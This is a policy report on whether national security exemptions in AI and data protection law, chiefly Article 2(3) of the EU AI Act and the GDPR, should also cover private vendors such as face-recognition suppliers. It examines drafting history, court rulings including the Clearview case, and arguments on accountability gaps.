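# Should national security exemptions in AI law cover private vendors?

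## What a security exemption removes, and who can benefit

A national security exemption takes security work outside the scope of a law. Many laws on artificial intelligence (AI) and personal data contain one, and some also relax their rules for the police. The usual justification is that intelligence services and armies do secret and often urgent work that an ordinary regulator is badly placed to inspect. But governments buy much of their security technology from private companies, many of which also have civilian customers. Should a company that builds a system for an intelligence service share the service's exemption, or follow the same rules as any other business?

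A company might sell the same face-search system to an intelligence service, a police force and a chain of shops. The customer supplies a photograph or a camera feed, and the software compares each face with a stored gallery and returns the closest matches. The software and its faults are the same for all three customers, but the galleries differ (foreign agents, wanted suspects, known shoplifters), and so does what happens to a person after a match.

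One such company is the face recognition firm Corsight AI, which works with law enforcement, airports and retailers, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight Biometrics News*. Its partner Digital Barriers says the two firms won a place among three approved suppliers for British police, in a rollout worth about £20 million that would increase the national fleet of camera vans from 10 to more than 50. National Herald's *UK facial recognition rollout linked to Israeli tech used in Gaza* discusses that contract alongside a March 2024 New York Times report, which found that Israel's cyber-intelligence unit was using Corsight-linked systems at checkpoints in Gaza. The AI Incident Database, a public log of reported AI failures, lists alleged misidentifications in the Gaza programme, including the widely reported detention of the poet Mosab Abu Toha in November 2023. In Britain, Essex police paused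 their use of facial recognition cameras after a study found racial bias, according to Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, which also cites a separate National Physical Laboratory study that found no statistically significant difference between groups. All of this evidence comes from press reports and company statements, and it does not establish that the different customers used the same version of the software.

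### Duties, liability and evidence

People arguing about exemptions often conflate three kinds of protection that apply at different times. If the face-search system wrongly matches a man to someone on a watchlist and officers detain him, what he has lost depends on which protection the company holds.

An exemption removes duties that apply before any harm occurs. The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Before selling one, the provider must train and test it on data that meets quality criteria, and must write technical documentation detailed enough for an authority to judge whether it complies. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, kept these duties and simplified some of them for smaller firms. The Act also provides for high-risk systems to be registered, and some customers must assess the effect on fundamental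 rights before using one. If an exemption lifts all these duties, the man loses the chance that a test on a wider range of faces would have caught the fault before it affected him. He also loses the documentation that a regulator or his lawyer could later have asked to see.

An exemption does not automatically remove a person's right to sue or free the company from every other law. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) that EU data protection law can still bind a vendor exempt from the AI Act, for instance where private companies first collected the personal data. The Act's high-risk duties for law enforcement and border control systems apply only from 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, so for now they do not bind an exempt company's competitors either.

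A single statute can create both a duty and liability for breaching it. Illinois's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) requires companies to inform people in writing and obtain a written release before scanning their faces. Anyone aggrieved by a violation can sue for $1,000 if it was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless or intentional, or for actual damages if those are higher. A company the Act does not cover has no such duty and cannot be sued under it. People it harms could still sue for ordinary negligence, but they would have to prove their losses, whereas the Act sets a minimum sum.

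An immunity or a defence applies after the harm, by removing liability. Immunity from suit prevents anyone from taking the company to court, while a defence lets the case begin and may defeat it later. The US Supreme Court drew this distinction for government contractors in February 2026, in a case against GEO Group, which runs immigration detention centres. GEO said it had only followed the immigration agency's instructions, and it appealed immediately when the trial court refused to dismiss the suit. According to SCOTUSblog, Justice Elena Kagan's opinion held that the rule GEO relied on gives contractors "a defense to liability" and not immunity, so the appeal had to wait for a final judgment. The protection covers contractors who acted lawfully and within the government's authorisation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Justices Nix Fast Appeal in GEO $1-Per-Day Forced Labor Case*.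 A separate US rule, the government contractor defence, protects a company whose design the government specified and approved.

If the face-search company had a defence of this sort but no exemption, it would still have to test and document the system, and a regulator could still fine it for failing to. The detained man might collect nothing from the company if the court accepted that the agency ordered the thing that harmed him. But if his case survived its early stages, the court could order the company to hand over documents, and he might learn why the system picked him out.

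Secrecy can end a case even when the company has no exemption or defence. In the Ninth Circuit's *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* (2010), five men said that the CIA had flown them to secret detention and torture abroad, and that Jeppesen, a private company, had planned the flights. Before Jeppesen answered the complaint, the US government intervened and asked for dismissal. It relied on the state secrets privilege, its power to keep evidence out of court on security grounds, and on two declarations from the CIA's director, one of them classified. The judges "reluctantly" dismissed the suit because it could not go on without exposing secrets. They stressed that nobody had decided whether the allegations were true, and they did not rule on whether Jeppesen owed the men anything. A vendor cannot plan on this outcome, since the privilege belongs to the government, which may choose not to invoke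 it.

Secrecy also limits scrutiny outside the courts. Prabu and Wisniak (2026), in *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability*, describe how Serbia's government cited national security when it refused to show the equality commissioner the algorithm behind the country's social benefits. Spain gave the same reason for refusing to release the source code of BOSCO, a program that decides who gets help with electricity bills, after the civil society group Civio asked for it in 2018. In 2025, seven years after the request, Spain's Supreme Court rejected the security argument and ordered the government to grant access. Neither program involved espionage, and both governments withheld the information without needing an exemption from an AI law.

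### Who does what in a government purchase

The AI Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops a system and puts it on the market, and a deployer uses it. In the example, the company is the provider in all three sales, and the intelligence service, the police and the shops are deployers. "Contractor" is the usual word in American law for a company that works for the government under a contract. "Vendor" here is the broader term for a private company that builds, sells or runs a system for a government body.

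These roles can overlap. If the intelligence service sends its photographs to the company and the company's own analysts run the searches, the vendor does the agency's work as well as supplying its tools. A customer that turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one can also become its provider under the Act, in place of the original company. The original company must still give the new provider the technical documentation, describe known failure modes and allow access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change from the start.

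Responsibility for a wrong match is similarly split between the company and its customer. The company chose the training data, while the customer usually decides whose faces go into the gallery, how close a match must be to trigger an alert, and whether an officer checks the result before acting on it. Any of these decisions may have led to the man's detention, and as an outsider he has little way of telling which.

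Governments buy AI systems instead of building them partly because the technology developed in private firms. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that nuclear technology, by contrast, began as a wartime government programme, and that no private company has ever had authority to build nuclear weapons. Vogiatzoglou's Verfassungsblog article adds that security agencies may lack the money and staff to develop AI systems alone, and that useful systems tend to start with commercial providers and reach the military later.

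European governments buy surveillance technology from private companies. Prabu and Wisniak report that French travel authorities have used risk assessments from the company Idemia since 2016 to flag passengers by their routes and payment methods. For the 2024 Paris Olympics, the French government turned to Wintics, Videtics, Orange Business and ChapsVision for cameras that look for "abnormal behavior" in crowds. Serbia bought face recognition from a Swedish company, Griffeye. Governments' dependence on suppliers also gives those companies some say over how their products are used. The AI company Anthropic resisted pressure from the Pentagon to remove safeguards against the use of its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, according to Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*.

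Buying on this scale makes the wording of an exemption more important. An exemption that covers only officials leaves the companies that make many of the systems subject to the law, while one that also covers suppliers exempts part of a commercial industry along with the agencies it serves.

### By actor, by purpose, by contract

Legislatures word exemptions in three main ways. Some exempt an actor, such as state bodies, without mentioning their suppliers. The Illinois biometric law imposes its duties on private entities and states that "A private entity does not include a State or local government agency." Others exempt a purpose. Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes systems on the market or in use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", regardless of who does the work. Still others exempt work done under a government contract. The same Illinois law has a separate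 clause for a contractor "when working for that State agency or local unit of government", which suggests that exempting the agency does not by itself exempt its vendor.

The choice of wording changes what the face-search company owes on each of its three sales.

| The exemption names | Sale to the intelligence service | Sale to the police | Sale to the shops |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actor | Service free, company bound | Police free, company bound | Shops and company bound |
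| The purpose | Both free, if the company sells that version for security work only | Police and company bound | Shops and company bound |
| The contract | Company free while it works for the service | Company free while it works for the police | Company bound |

The condition in the purpose row matters most for the example company because it sells a single product to everyone. Under Recital 24 of the AI Act, an explanatory passage in the law's preamble, a provider that markets one system for security and also for policing or civilian use must make the system comply with the Act. The intelligence service may still use it without the Act applying to that use. Verfassungsblog concludes that vendors who supply both kinds of customer will have to develop at least two kinds of system, one compliant and one not. A company that finds this too expensive will get little from the exemption.

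The exemption in the contract row is also narrower than it looks. The Illinois clause covers work for state and local bodies, so a company working for a federal intelligence service could not rely on it. LexBlog reports that an Illinois appeals court has since held that a government contract alone does not give a company blanket protection.

### Accountability gaps

In this report, an accountability gap is a harm for which neither the agency nor the vendor answers to a regulator, a court or a legislature. This test is stricter and more useful here than treating any exemption as a hole in the law, as critics often do. Prabu and Wisniak write that the AI Act "effectively gives governments a free pass". That may be right about the Act, but an agency or a company might also have to answer to bodies other than the AI regulator.

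Under the test, whether the detained man faces a gap depends on who held him. If a shop's guards did, there is no gap, because regulators can act against both the shop and the company, and he can sue them. If the police did, he can challenge the detention in court, and the company must meet the AI Act's duties once they begin to apply, though the Act grants law enforcement several exceptions. The case is harder if the intelligence service held him, because a purpose exemption shuts out the AI regulator and secrecy may end his suit against the company, as it ended the one against Jeppesen. That leaves the legislature. If a parliamentary committee learns of the detention and questions the service, someone has answered for it and there is no gap, even if the committee meets in private and the man never receives an apology or a payment. An arrangement can therefore pass the test and still treat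 him badly.

There are three positions on how far the vendor's protection should go. The first would exempt security work whoever does it, because the reasons for the exemption lie in the task and still apply when the state hires help. The second would exempt only the state, so a company would stay under ordinary law even when its customer does not. The third, a middle position, would protect a vendor only for what the government directed it to do. If the man was detained because of poor training data that the company chose on its own, the company would have no obligations under the exempting law on the first position but would be responsible on the other two. If he was detained because of a match threshold that the intelligence service ordered the company to set, the middle position would protect the company and the state-only position would not.

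## The case for exempting the work, whoever does it

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act already exempts security work, whoever does it. EU governments secured this exemption through the Council of the European Union, where member states negotiate EU laws. Its wording goes further than the reasons the governments gave for it.

### What Article 2(3) covers

Article 2(3) has three sentences in the copy of the Act kept by ETO, a research group that collects AI laws. Under the first, the competence sentence, the Act does not apply outside the scope of EU law and does not affect member states' competences (their legal powers) over national security, "regardless of the type of entity entrusted by the Member States" with the task. The second, the purpose sentence, excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as somebody sells, installs or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security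 purposes", again whatever the type of entity. The third, the output sentence, deals with systems that nobody has put on the EU market but whose results someone uses in the EU for those purposes. For example, an American company might run face searches on its own computers and send the matches to a European service.

The phrase "in so far" ties the exemption to each sale and each use, so the Act can treat the face-search company's three customers differently. "With or without modification" means that an army can use an unmodified commercial product as freely as a specially ordered version.

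The purpose sentence applies to placing a system on the market, putting it into service, and using it. Vendors place systems on the market. Putting into service also covers an organisation that starts using a system it built for itself, so an agency's own programmers and its outside supplier get the exemption on the same terms. The Commission's 2021 draft exempted systems "developed or used" for military purposes, but the final text does not mention development. Vendors lose little from this change because, as the European Commission explains, research, development and prototyping before release fall outside the Act for everyone. The testing and documentation duties take effect when the company sells the system, and the exemption removes them at that point.

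The word "exclusively" limits vendors most. The Commission's summary describes exempt systems as "exclusively designed" for security, which would make the developer's intention decisive, whereas the Act itself bases the exemption on sale and use. Laag, in *Beyond the Scope*, a master's thesis on the clause, asks whether the developer settles the matter beforehand or the user settles it later. Article 2(3) sets up no procedure for deciding, so a company can in practice classify its own product and wait to see whether anyone disagrees.

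The remaining phrase, "regardless of the type of entity", appears in two versions. The competence sentence covers an entity that a member state has *entrusted* with a task, so the state must have done something to bring the company in. The purpose sentence requires only that the entity be "carrying out those activities". Suppose a company builds a watchlist tool on its own initiative and offers it only to intelligence services. No state has entrusted it with anything, yet the sale seems to fit the purpose sentence. In *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments*, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil liberties group, objected that an early draft left it unclear whether the exemption covered private companies acting "under their own initiative", without prior public procurement. The final wording appears to cover them.

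### The reasons behind it

Recital 24 bases the exemption on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. The EU has only the powers that its treaties give it, so on this reading a regulator enforcing EU law has no authority to supervise an intelligence service. The recital, as published at artificialintelligenceact.eu, also says that public international law is the "more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force and other military activities. For national security, lawmakers also relied on the operational needs of the work and the national rules that already govern it.

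This difference matters to the man whom an intelligence service detained after a wrong match. The law of war doesn't protect him if the service was working at home in peacetime. Without the AI Act, he has to rely mainly on his own country's law on its intelligence services, which may be strict or weak.

A defence ministry has practical as well as legal reasons to want vendors exempted, and the one most directly about vendors is equal treatment. Suppose two countries' security services use the same face search method, but one writes its software in-house and the other buys it. If the exemption covered only the state, the bought system would need test records, technical documentation and registration, while the in-house system would need none of them, even though a wrong match would pose the same risk to people in both countries. The rule would penalise buying, especially for services without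 the money and staff to build their own systems. It might even make systems worse, since a specialist company with many customers has probably tested its software on more faces than a small in-house team could.

Secrecy is another reason for the exemption. The documentation of a high-risk system describes its purpose, data and limits. For a system made for a single service, this shows what the service can detect and what it will miss. Every regulator or assessor who holds a copy adds to the risk of a leak.

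Ministries also worry that a regulator with power over the supplier would in effect have power over the agency. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a September note to the member states' ambassadors, describes a power in the draft Act for authorities to carry out random checks and order a provider to correct a system it had wrongly classed as low-risk. If an authority ordered the face-search company to change its matching software, the intelligence service's tool would change too, even though nobody had regulated the service. The Act also bans outright the sale and use of systems that build face databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet. If a service were free to use such a system but could not lawfully buy one, that freedom would be useful only in countries able to write their own.

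### How the clause grew

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 exempted only systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". It mentioned neither national security nor private companies. Later that year Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, proposed a compromise text that added national security to the exemption, as ECNL recorded.

France pushed hardest for the exemption. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) drew on more than 100 documents from closed meetings of the member states' ambassadors. According to the minutes of the 18 November 2022 meeting, France's representative said the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria backed the French position at a later meeting. A deputy in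 the lower house of the French parliament has since accused France of being the only country to seek a total exclusion for policing, citing a source quoted by the news site Disclose. On national security, however, France had support from other states, and Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* also attributed the exemption to the will of a number of member states.

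The Council formally and unanimously adopted its position in December 2022. Its version of Article 2(3) dropped the word "exclusively" and covered activities "concerning military, defence or national security", whatever type of entity carried them out. That would have been the widest exemption for vendors, because a company would not have needed a separate product for security customers. The European Parliament, voting in June 2023, kept the Commission's military-only sentence unchanged.

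The two sides still disagreed that autumn. In September Spain, by then chairing the Council, offered to narrow the wording to entities that member states had "entrusted" with security tasks, to bring the clause closer to the Data Act, another EU law the two institutions had just agreed. Talks in early October on the Act's scope were "inconclusive", according to a later note by the Council of the European Union. By 24 November Spain was telling the ambassadors that it was "imperative" to spell out the exception, but that Parliament appeared to have "no flexibility" to accept the Council's wording. According to the Council, Spain proposed moving national security into a sentence about the member states' powers and excluding systems outright only for military and defence purposes.

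Netzpolitik, a German news site, published the text that the Council brought to the final talks in December 2023. In the version that Henning reproduces in *The Member States' Wish List*, the competence sentence covers national security much as it does today, but the purpose sentence reads "exclusively for military or defence purposes". eucrim's *AI Act*, a summary of the deal announced on 9 December, describes the same division. Agence Europe called the security part of the deal a victory for the Council and noted that the military exemption also covered use by an external contractor.

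Unlike the December text, the published Act includes "national security" in the purpose sentence, beside "military" and "defence". Somebody added it after the December deal, probably during the weeks when, as Henning explained, experts from the three institutions still had to write the technical drafts. Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, according to European Sources Online. The addition mainly helped suppliers to intelligence services, since the competence sentence already protected the services themselves. A supplier now need only show that the sale was exclusively for national security, whereas under the December text it would have had to rely on the state having entrusted it with a task.

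A parliamentary source told Maggiore and colleagues that the battle "was one of the toughest and we lost it". The European Union has had one chance since to reopen the issue, in July 2026, when it amended Article 2 in three places but did not change paragraph 3.

### What civil society objected to

Many critics begin by objecting that the term is vague. EUobserver's *The AI Act should not contain exemptions for 'national security'*, an opinion piece, argued that national security has no strict, agreed definition, so any exemption for it is open to abuse. In Computer Weekly's *EU’s AI Act fails to protect the rule of law*, Ella Jakubowska of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, called it "a get-out-of-jail-free card" for countries and companies. Defenders can answer that the EU's highest court has a definition, which ECNL itself quotes. It covers activities capable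 of "seriously destabilising" a country's fundamental structures, such as terrorism. An ordinary burglary inquiry would not qualify. The term therefore has a meaning, but a government still applies it first, and a vendor selling to that government has good reason to accept its view.

The groups also feared that the exemption would bring banned systems back. *Potential loopholes in the AI Act could allow use of intrusive tech* (2023), a guest article on EDRi's site, warned that governments could "resuscitate" or "recycle" prohibited technology for national security. Prabu and Wisniak report that ECNL and two other groups have urged the Commission to take legal action over Hungary's use of facial recognition. They think Hungary could easily invoke the exemption to justify this use, though it has not done so.

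The usual reply is that other law still applies. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer who is critical of how states use algorithms, told Maggiore and colleagues that an exception in the Act does not make a practice lawful, because national and constitutional law also protects fundamental rights. According to Verfassungsblog, EU data protection law also still applies unless an AI system processes no personal data, or only the data of people outside the EU, and face search does process personal data. Rosamunde van Brakel of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel was less reassured, telling the same reporters that in most cases oversight begins only after the violation, and that the people affected are often badly placed to complain. Her criticism is strongest for a vendor's testing duties.

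ECNL's best argument is that the Act sets basic conditions for products and was never meant to regulate security policy. A system should be accurate, robust and secure, and should work as specified, and it is hard to see why an intelligence service would want to be exempt from that. A ministry might reply that it has no objection to these standards, and that it can write stricter tests into the contract than any regulator would demand. It has a motive to do so, since a tool that misses its target is useless to it. But a missed agent harms the service, while a false match harms the person it detains by mistake, so a buyer left to itself may test harder for the first kind of error than for the second.

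Products are also hard to sort by purpose. ECNL pointed out that developers will not distinguish a system for investigating organised drug crime from one for investigating a bomb threat. It cited Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group, which it said was nominally for national security but was allegedly also used, and abused, in law enforcement. Under Recital 24, a national security system used for policing falls back under the Act, and whoever puts it to that use must make it comply. A police force that did so would have to bring up to standard a system whose vendor never had to document it, and it might have no way to make the vendor help.

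A lawyer for the conservative group in the European Parliament told Maggiore and colleagues that France could ask the Chinese government for satellite pictures and buy the data. This is more an objection to intelligence sharing than to the clause, since the AI Act would not have covered buying photographs from a foreign state anyway. But the output sentence does let a foreign company analyse such pictures with AI and deliver the results without meeting the Act's duties.

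ECNL proposed wording that would have limited the military exemption to operations under the EU's common foreign and security policy, and allowed national security exemptions only for systems used by member states, without prejudice to EU law. Seven other organisations, including EDRi, endorsed it. The EDRi article proposed less, ruling out a blanket exemption and requiring risk and impact assessments before and during use. Governments would find this harder to refuse than full regulation, because the assessments could in principle stay secret.

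### A treaty with a similar exemption

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, faced the same problem with its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The treaty opened for signature in September 2024, and its first signatories included the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the EU, according to Eunews (2024).

Article 3 of the convention covers AI activities by public authorities and by private actors working on their behalf. A country need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law, including human rights law, and the country's democratic institutions. The convention does not cover matters of national defence. As in the AI Act, the exemption depends on the activity, so it can cover a contractor's work. Unlike the AI Act, the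 convention attaches a condition to the exemption and treats a company acting for an agency as it treats the agency. If the agency's work must respect human rights law, so must the work it contracts out, and the state is responsible for both.

The treaty requires each country to address the risks from companies acting on their own account, either by applying the treaty's obligations to them directly or by taking other appropriate measures. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, records declarations of both kinds. Ukraine opted for other measures. The EU declared that it would apply the treaty's principles to private actors through the AI Act, adding that other EU law may also contribute. A vendor exempt under Article 2(3) of the AI Act therefore gains no new duties from the treaty through that Act.

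None of this is binding yet. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026, as Council of Europe (2026) announced, and Albania's signature a month later brought the signatories to 21. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, and its ratification was the only one on record at the end of June 2026, so the convention still needed four more, at least three of them from member countries.

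### Which reasons reach the vendor's own work

The reasons for Article 2(3) are much stronger for an agency's use of a system than for a company's design and testing of it.

Under the EU treaties, national security is a responsibility of the member states, which plainly includes deciding whom to look for and what to do about a match. Arguably, it also includes telling a company what to build. When a service commissions a face-search tool and sets out what it must find, the specification is itself security work, and a regulator who rewrote it would be interfering. But a tool that a company designs on its own initiative is a commercial product until a service buys it. The EU's power over the internal market exists to set rules for products on sale, and lawmakers based the 2026 amendments to the Act on that power. The competence sentence fits this distinction well because it requires that a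 state has entrusted the task, but the purpose sentence does not make the distinction.

International law is an even weaker check on vendors because it mainly binds states and their armed forces. It is a reasonable substitute for the AI Act when a commander decides how to use a targeting system, but it places few direct duties on the company that chose the training data. Unless the state passes its own obligations on through the contract, this argument leaves open who checks the company's work.

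The worry that regulators could constrain the state through its suppliers is sound for bans but weaker for ordinary duties such as testing and documentation. If a government may use a kind of system that the Act prohibits, exempting the agency but not its supplier would leave most governments unable to obtain it. Anyone who objects to the agency obtaining such a system is objecting to the agency's freedom to use it, and regulating the vendor is a roundabout way of taking that freedom away. By contrast, a company can test its face-matching software on a wider range of faces before delivery without any official learning whom the service is looking for. Testing takes time and money, and may delay an urgent purchase, but the service can still buy the tool. The ministry's fear is more reasonable where a regulator could order changes after delivery.

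The need for secrecy also differs between the agency's use and the company's product. The agency's gallery, targets and match threshold can all reveal an operation. Error rates for a product that the company also sells in a civilian version reveal very little. A system built for one service falls in between, since its test results may expose what it fails to detect. Even then, secrecy is a reason to restrict who reads the file, but not obviously a reason to have no file. The negotiators knew this, because they were taking that approach with the police in the same talks. The November 2023 note proposed that police forces register high-risk systems in a secure, non-public database with limited information, and excluded sensitive operational data from several other duties. Intelligence work is more sensitive than policing, as governments could point out, but that calls for fewer readers, perhaps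 only people with security clearance.

Equal treatment looks like the strongest reason, because it is the only one directly about vendors. It supports applying the same rules to built and bought systems, but a legislature could do that either by exempting both or by requiring the same tests of both. The argument also assumes that the two cases differ only in who wrote the code. An agency's own engineers work under its chain of command and, in many countries, are subject to oversight by a parliamentary committee. A company's engineers answer to managers who have other customers and a product to sell, and who may prefer not to disclose a known fault. The argument would be hard to resist if the company's work came under the same supervision as the agency's, but Article 2(3) grants the exemption whether or not it does.

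## The case for exempting only the state

On the narrowest view, a security exemption does not cover vendors, because it only reflects a limit on a legislature's power over states. The EU cannot run its member states' intelligence services, and Britain cannot regulate the police of Brazil. That limit does not protect companies, so a legislature that can regulate them can do so whoever their customers are and however secret their work. Much of the legal support for this view comes from two judgments by the EU Court of Justice on 6 October 2020, six months before the Commission proposed the AI Act.

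### Telephone records and the intelligence agencies

One of the two cases came from Britain, where ministers had used a power in the Telecommunications Act 1984 to make telephone and internet companies hand over customer records in bulk to the security and intelligence agencies. The records showed who had contacted whom, when, where and how, but not what people said. Privacy International, a London charity, sued in 2015, and the tribunal hearing its complaint asked the EU Court whether EU law applied. The British government argued that it did not, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states.

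The other judgment, La Quadrature du Net, concerned French and Belgian laws and is named after a French digital rights group that was among those suing. Both countries made communications companies keep everyone's traffic and location records for a year in case the authorities wanted them. France could also order companies to run automated analysis on their own networks to look for patterns that might point to terrorism.

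The governments relied on an exemption in the ePrivacy Directive, the EU law on the confidentiality of communications, for state activities concerning security and defence. The Court accepted that the exemption existed but asked who was handling the data. The directive regulates how communications companies handle data, so it also covers laws that order them to store records or pass them on, even when the purpose is national security. If an agency intercepts communications itself, without requiring anything of the companies, the directive does not apply and people must rely mainly on national law for protection.

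The Court ruled out general and indiscriminate transfers of data to the agencies, which was the British practice. But it let a state order companies to keep everyone's records for a limited period when it faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable, provided a court or an independent body can review the order. Applying the law to a company therefore need not stop the security work, but it does mean that someone has to justify it.

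*La Quadrature du Net* is also the source of the EU's definition of national security, which emphasises threats that could seriously destabilise a country. According to Verfassungsblog, the Court distinguished these threats by their nature and seriousness from the general and permanent risk of disturbances or serious crime, which belongs to public security. Vogiatzoglou points out that the distinction depends partly on time, and that nobody building a product can apply it in advance. The same face-search tool might help stop an imminent attack one month and support routine policing the next.

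Vogiatzoglou also draws from the judgment a broad rule that the exemption covers only what governments do without any private actor. The facts support a narrower rule. The state had forced the telephone companies to work for the agencies and to supply their customers' records. A vendor chooses to work under a contract, and might handle only data that the agency supplies. Because the vendor chose the work, its claim to be exempt looks weaker as a matter of fairness. But the Court's reasoning depended on a directive written for communications companies, and no equivalent exists for companies that write face-search software. Applying the rule to vendors therefore requires a law that already covers them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers those that handle personal data.

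### Clearview and the British regulator

The GDPR has governed most handling of personal data in the EU since 2018, and Britain kept its own version after leaving. Two of the four exemptions in Article 2(2) matter here. Article 2(2)(d) exempts "competent authorities", such as police forces, when they investigate and prosecute crime, because a separate Law Enforcement Directive governs that work. A vendor can hardly claim this exemption, since it is limited to a type of actor. Article 2(2)(a) exempts any processing done "in the course of an activity" that EU law does not cover, whoever does it, so a supplier might argue that it works in the course of its customer's activity.

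Clearview AI, an American company that sells face searches to police and security agencies, has tested that argument in the British courts. In *ICO v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the Upper Tribunal described how automated programs copy photographs from public web pages, with any caption, the page's address and the name on a linked social media profile. Clearview's software turns each face into a long list of numbers and stores similar faces near one another. A customer uploads a photograph and gets back up to 120 similar pictures, with links to their sources. A green circle marks a very close likeness and an amber one a weaker likeness. The system gives no percentage of confidence, and the customer decides whether the pictures show the same person.

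By October 2022 Clearview's database held more than 20 billion images and was growing by an estimated 75 million a day. Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives a reported figure above 60 billion. British organisations ran 721 trial searches between June 2019 and March 2020. After the trial Clearview sold only to customers outside Britain and the EU, in countries including the United States, Brazil, Mexico and Panama. But the database inevitably included people in Britain, and each search compared the uploaded face with everyone in it.

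In May 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, fined Clearview £7,552,800. It also ordered the company to stop collecting and using British residents' data and to delete what it held. Clearview appealed to the First-tier Tribunal, arguing that its business was outside the law's territorial scope.

The First-tier Tribunal disagreed about the GDPR's territorial reach. Under Article 3(2)(b), the GDPR covers a foreign company whose processing is "related to" monitoring people's behaviour inside the protected territory. The tribunal found that Clearview's customers did monitor people, since they used the results to learn where someone had been, what he did and whom he knew, and that they could not have done so without Clearview's database. Yet on 17 October 2023 it ruled for Clearview. It reasoned that all the customers did law enforcement or national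 security work and that one government may not control what another does, so Clearview's processing took place in the course of an activity outside EU law.

The tribunal had given a reason for leaving the customers alone, but it never explained why that reason also covered their supplier. 5 Essex Chambers' *A clearer view of material scope?* (2025) noted at the time that Clearview is not a foreign government, though its customers may well be. The ICO appealed. Clearview's general counsel called the appeal "meritless", according to Biometric Update's *UK tribunal reinstates fine against Clearview AI clarifies GDPR scope*, but three Upper Tribunal judges upheld it on 6 October 2025.

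### How the judges read Article 2(2)(a)

The ICO and Clearview each proposed a wide reading of the exemption, but the Upper Tribunal instead accepted that of Privacy International, which had joined the case on the ICO's side. On this reading, Article 2(2)(a) covers only activities over which the member states kept control when they gave powers to the EU, including national security and foreign policy. It divides responsibility between the EU and its members and does not deal with foreign states, because international law already protects them. Lawyers on opposing sides had compared the EU to a members' club, and the judges thought it would be strange for the club's rules to provide for non-members.

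Supporters of exempting only the state have relied on EU judgments that read the GDPR's national security exemption strictly. In a Latvian case about drivers' penalty points, the EU Court of Justice held that the exemption covers only processing by state authorities to safeguard national security, or for an activity of the same kind. It is not enough that an activity is typical of a state. A 2020 case, *Schrems II*, is closer to a vendor's position. Facebook's Irish subsidiary was sending users' data to its American parent, where US security agencies could demand access to it. The Court held that the GDPR still covered this commercial transfer between two companies, whatever the agencies might do with the data later, although the agencies' own use of the data fell outside the GDPR.

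An Austrian case from 2024 is less helpful to the state-only position. The Court said that the exemption refers to categories of activity, not categories of persons, public or private. Taken alone, that sentence might allow a company to qualify. But in the same judgment the Court repeated that the exemption exists solely for state authorities working to safeguard national security, and held that a security agency loses it when doing other work. On the most natural reading, a body must be a state authority and must also be doing exempt work.

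The judges in the British case did not have to rule on a supplier to the EU's own intelligence services, because Clearview had no customers among them. They also acknowledged that no EU judgment settles how Article 2(2)(a) treats the activities of foreign states. A court in the EU could therefore rule differently, although the strict wording of the Latvian judgment makes that unlikely.

### The back door

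Clearview's best argument starts from the principle that lawmakers do not legislate in vain. The EU treaties already keep member states' security work out of the EU's hands, and international law already puts foreign states beyond its reach. Clearview's barrister, Anya Proops, said a clause confirming either of these would achieve nothing, so Article 2(2)(a) must have another purpose. She proposed that it protects outsiders whose work is bound up with a state's own, so that regulators cannot control the state through the "back door". When an officer uploads a face, she argued, the officer's inquiry and Clearview's search are parts of the same activity, so a regulator who changes the search also changes a tool used by a foreign police force.

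The Upper Tribunal reasoned that, on Clearview's reading, the clause would have a real effect only if it shielded companies that international law leaves the EU free to regulate. That would mean the legislators had chosen to go further than respect for other states requires, and the judges found no sign of that choice in the GDPR. They also saw no problem with a clause that merely confirms a limit, since EU legislation contains many such clauses and member states find them reassuring.

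The judges then looked at what happens in a search. The customer uploads a photograph, Clearview searches its own database and sends a report, and the customer decides what to do with it. Neither takes part in the other's task. Clearview had also copied and indexed the faces long before any officer asked about one of them, and Proops accepted that nothing had merged at that stage. The judges observed that, by her logic, any two parties exchanging electronic data in a transaction would merge. This seems the stronger of their answers because it does not depend on guessing what legislators meant.

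The judges were less persuasive about the practical effect on foreign police. They noted Proops's concession that states could carry out their functions without Clearview, but that is true of almost any tool and does not help a force that has come to rely on one. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports the company's argument that an order to delete data could end its business. If so, a British regulator's decision would affect detectives in other countries. But other countries' laws on suppliers, including export controls, tax and labour law, routinely affect governments without being described as regulation of those governments. A minimum wage law that applies to a foreign army's boot supplier, for example, is not described as regulating the army.

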